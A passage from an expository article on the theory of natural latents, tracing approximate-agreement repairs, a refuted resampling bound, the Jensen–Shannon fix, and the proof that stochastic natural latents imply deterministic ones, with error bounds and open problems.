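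Several readers doubted that a good theory should rule out large conceptual changes from a few bits of information. One imagined a short paper that decides between two rival theories of how the brain works. Its abstract contains few bits, yet reading it could change every concept a researcher uses. Another reader expected such sudden changes, as in a phase transition, and would worry only if they were common. The reader who raised the brain example suggested that a realistic agent would keep a probability and a separate latent for each hypothesis. Dana's latent does roughly this, and it suits Alice and Bob too.

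### Partial repairs

Wentworth and Lorell's first repair specifies how each agent builds a latent. Each agent redraws every chunk from its distribution given the other chunks, much as in the 2022 definition but only once, and uses the redrawn values as the latent. Alice's latent almost always contains the message and Bob's is almost always noise, so the two still differ by about a million bits of information. But given the same value of the latent, Alice's and Bob's forecasts of the chunks differ by only about 100 bits.

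A bound of this kind holds in general. Let D be the divergence between the agents' distributions over n chunks.

1. The agents' rules for redrawing any one chunk differ by at most D on average, because the divergence of a whole distribution is at least that of any of its conditional parts.
2. The chunks together with all n redrawn values therefore diverge by at most (n + 1)D.
3. Forecasts of the chunks given the redrawn values are one part of that larger distribution, so on average they also diverge by at most (n + 1)D.

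For the channel, this gives 150 bits. Wentworth and Lorell called their bound mediocre because of the factor of n, and thought the proof could be improved a lot. The bound is tolerable for two or three chunks.

A second repair, from later in 2024, uses a single rule for computing the latent from the chunks and varies the probabilities of the hypotheses. If the latent is natural to within ε for every choice of probabilities, it is natural to within ε under each hypothesis alone, since one choice gives that hypothesis probability 1. The proof is trivial, but the repair handles the channel well. When the hypotheses are equally likely, Alice's latent has a redundancy error of about 500,000 bits and Bob's has a mediation error of the same size, so both fail. Dana's latent passes for any choice of probabilities, with an error of at most about 1 bit.

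A more ambitious version requires only that, at one set of weights, the errors are at most ε and do not change to first order when the weights shift slightly. The redundancy half of this version holds, with an error of at most ε/α under a hypothesis with weight α. But for a hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, this bound allows an error of 10⁻⁹ bits to grow to about a million bits.

The mediation half fails. Suppose two fair coins always match under one hypothesis and always differ under the other. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the coins are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent, and a slight shift in the weights doesn't change its error to first order. But under either hypothesis alone, the coins share one bit of information that the constant doesn't explain. A latent can therefore stay natural under small changes of weight and still fail to mediate under each hypothesis.

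Wentworth and Lorell also considered building the theory around one true distribution that both agents try to approximate. A commenter on their 2025 paper pointed out that the assumption of identical predictions still has no version that tolerates errors, although a version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs partly avoids the problem.

### A plausible theorem about resampling

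Wentworth and Lorell call latents that meet the older conditions *stochastic* natural latents, because they may contain noise. They call those that meet the 2025 condition *deterministic* natural latents. Stochastic latents are easier to test for in data, while deterministic ones give cleaner guarantees of translation. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever two chunks have a stochastic natural latent, they also have a deterministic one with a comparable error. The limit on the error matters because, as the discussion of *$500 Bounty Problem* notes, some deterministic latent always qualifies if the error may grow with the system.

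In August 2025 they published a proof with a factor of 9. Wentworth explained it in the comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, using the mirror that fogs up and the skin that gets goose pimples at about the same temperature:

1. Replace the temperature with a new one, drawn from the range that the state of the mirror indicates. The mirror now separates this new latent perfectly from the skin.
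2. Find a latent at least as good on every condition that nobody can improve on one condition without making another worse.
3. Merge any values of that latent that give the same forecast of the mirror. What remains is roughly "fogging temperature" or "not".

The first step relied on a separate theorem, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. If both chunks give nearly the same information about a latent, it seems that redrawing the latent from one of them should leave it nearly redundant. The post called the claim intuitive but surprisingly tricky to prove.

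The factor-of-9 bound on the error after resampling is false. Gillen and Harwood were trying to improve the factor when they found a flaw in the proof, after about 20 hours of working through it (*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, 2026). With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until the error after resampling could exceed the original error by any factor.

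For example, suppose every fire sets off an alarm, and one alarm in ten is false. The first chunk is whether the alarm rings, and the second is whether there is a fire. The latent is also whether there is a fire, so the second chunk determines it exactly. The first chunk leaves some doubt about the latent, but only on the rare days when the alarm rings.

If we redraw the latent from the alarm alone, then whenever the alarm rings, the new latent is "fire" with a probability of 90%, even if the alarm is false. Someone who has seen that there is no fire would give "fire" almost no probability, and the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of one over that probability.

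| How often the alarm rings | Redundancy error after resampling, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 1 day in 1,000 | 2.8 times |
| 1 day in a million | 4.7 times |
| 1 day in 10¹² | 8.5 times |
| 1 day in 10⁹⁰ | 58 times |

The factor has no upper limit, although it grows slowly. Some of the published counterexamples used probabilities of around 10⁻⁹⁰.

### Changing the measure of error

For a while, Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of the theory. They looked for simpler counterexamples and asked whether KL divergence was the right measure.

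At the end of October 2025 Lorell published a proof, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each of two distributions with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

M gives every outcome at least half the probability that P gives it, so no outcome can add more than 1 bit to the divergence, however unlikely Q makes it. This removes the logarithm that caused the problem with the alarm. The square root of this divergence behaves like a distance, so the errors from successive changes add up in a controlled way. The new theorem covers both mediation and redundancy, whereas the failed one covered only redundancy.

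Because the Jensen–Shannon error is capped, it can be small even when a lot of information is lost. Suppose a channel delivers a million-bit message correctly except one time in a thousand, when it delivers noise. If the latent is the input, its Jensen–Shannon redundancy error at the output is less than 0.002 bits, yet the output leaves 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the input on average. A small error therefore limits how often failures occur, but not how much information is lost when they do. The theorems about translation are stated in terms of that lost information.

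### From stochastic to deterministic

The proof failed, but the conjecture remained open under the original measure. Gillen and Harwood searched for counterexamples by computer. In their search over pairs of two-valued chunks, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. For three-valued chunks, the largest reliable ratios clustered around 1.79. They also nearly proved the conjecture for two-valued chunks whose values are equally likely.

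The coin and its careless record show that a noisy latent can have a smaller error than the best deterministic one. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) treats the coin's result and the record as copies of a hidden original, each wrong about 5.3% of the time. The hidden original is an exact mediator, and its two redundancy errors add up to 0.34 bits. The best deterministic latent is the coin's result, with an error of 0.47 bits.

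Gillen and Harwood hoped to get a general proof from three latents that are always available: a constant, a copy of the first chunk and a copy of the second. The best of these was often close to the best deterministic latent. A commenter showed that the three can't suffice, using two strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are unrelated. The shared first half is an exact natural latent, but each of the three has an error of k bits.

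Lorell finally proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models and Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. For any two chunks with finitely many values and any latent Λ, there is a deterministic function Γ of the chunks such that

H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Γ) ≤ C · [I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)]

where C is the same for every system. This uses the KL-based errors of the original conjecture, so the theorem holds even though the resampling step in its first proof does not. Someone who had written the conjecture in Lean independently was able to derive that version from Lorell's proof.

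Contributors have since lowered C from 1,771 to 96. According to the discussion of *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, a separate Lean proof shows that C must be at least about 1.948. Another Lean proof covers any number of chunks and the full range from weak to strong redundancy, but its constant depends on the number of chunks.

A factor of 96 is too large for many of the theory's examples. For Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips, the coin's bias is a stochastic latent with a total error of about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most about 96 bits. But a constant latent already has an error of only 3.9 bits. The theorem is informative only when the stochastic error is less than about a hundredth of the information the chunks share. Lorell hopes to reduce the factor to between 2 and 5 and to find a proof that people can follow,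 since the present one is too unwieldy to write out in prose.

One commenter wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent explains at least as much of what the chunks share as the original latent does, and only its redundancy error may grow. Another commenter obtained a counterexample from Anthropic's Claude that shows this version is false. It uses the coin and the careless record again, with a latent that shows the coin's result 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. This latent has a mediation error of 0.526 bits, meaning it leaves that much of the 0.531 shared bits unexplained, and a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. A constant latent leaves all 0.531 bits unexplained, so it doesn't qualify, and any other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits. The ratio between the two redundancy errors grows without limit as the original latent shows the result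 more rarely. However, the counterexample fails if the mediation error may rise by 0.006 bits, because the constant then qualifies.

### How small the errors can be

A bound helps only if latents with small errors exist. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) gives an equation that links the errors for any two chunks and any latent:

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

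The redundancy errors add up to the amount of information the latent contains beyond the shared information, plus the amount of shared information it fails to explain. For two normally distributed measurements with correlation ρ, a latent that explains all the shared information must have a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits for at least one of them. This minimum approaches half a bit as the measurements become more alike, but is zero when they are identical.

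Accepting some mediation error helps, but only up to a point. The smallest value that all three errors can stay within is

½ log₂[(1 + ρ)² / (1 + 2ρ)]

which approaches 0.21 bits as ρ approaches 1. For the two halves of the string tree it is about 0.20 bits. These floors apply to stochastic latents, so deterministic ones can't do better. A fifth of a bit is small if the measurements share 20 bits, and most of the total if they share a quarter of a bit, so an error means little until one compares it with the information at stake.

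When no good natural latent exists, one might still want the largest redund, a nearly redundant variable that contains almost everything in every other such variable. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* asks whether one always exists. A reader has proposed a counterexample in which two chunks share a long string of bits that is occasionally erased. Each bit is nearly redundant by itself, but the error of a variable that keeps all of them grows with the string's length.

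The finite guarantees now stand as follows.

| Guarantee | Status |
|---|---|
| A mediator determines every redund, to within the sum of the three errors | Proved |
| Agents with identical predictions have matching natural latents | Proved |
| Agents with nearly identical predictions have matching natural latents | False in general; repaired for forecasts from resampled latents, and for latents that stay natural at every mixture weight |
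| Resampling roughly conserves redundancy | False under the KL divergence; proved under the Jensen–Shannon divergence |
| A stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one | Proved for the sum of the errors; the best constant for two chunks is between 1.948 and 96 |
| A largest approximate redund always exists | Open, with a proposed counterexample |
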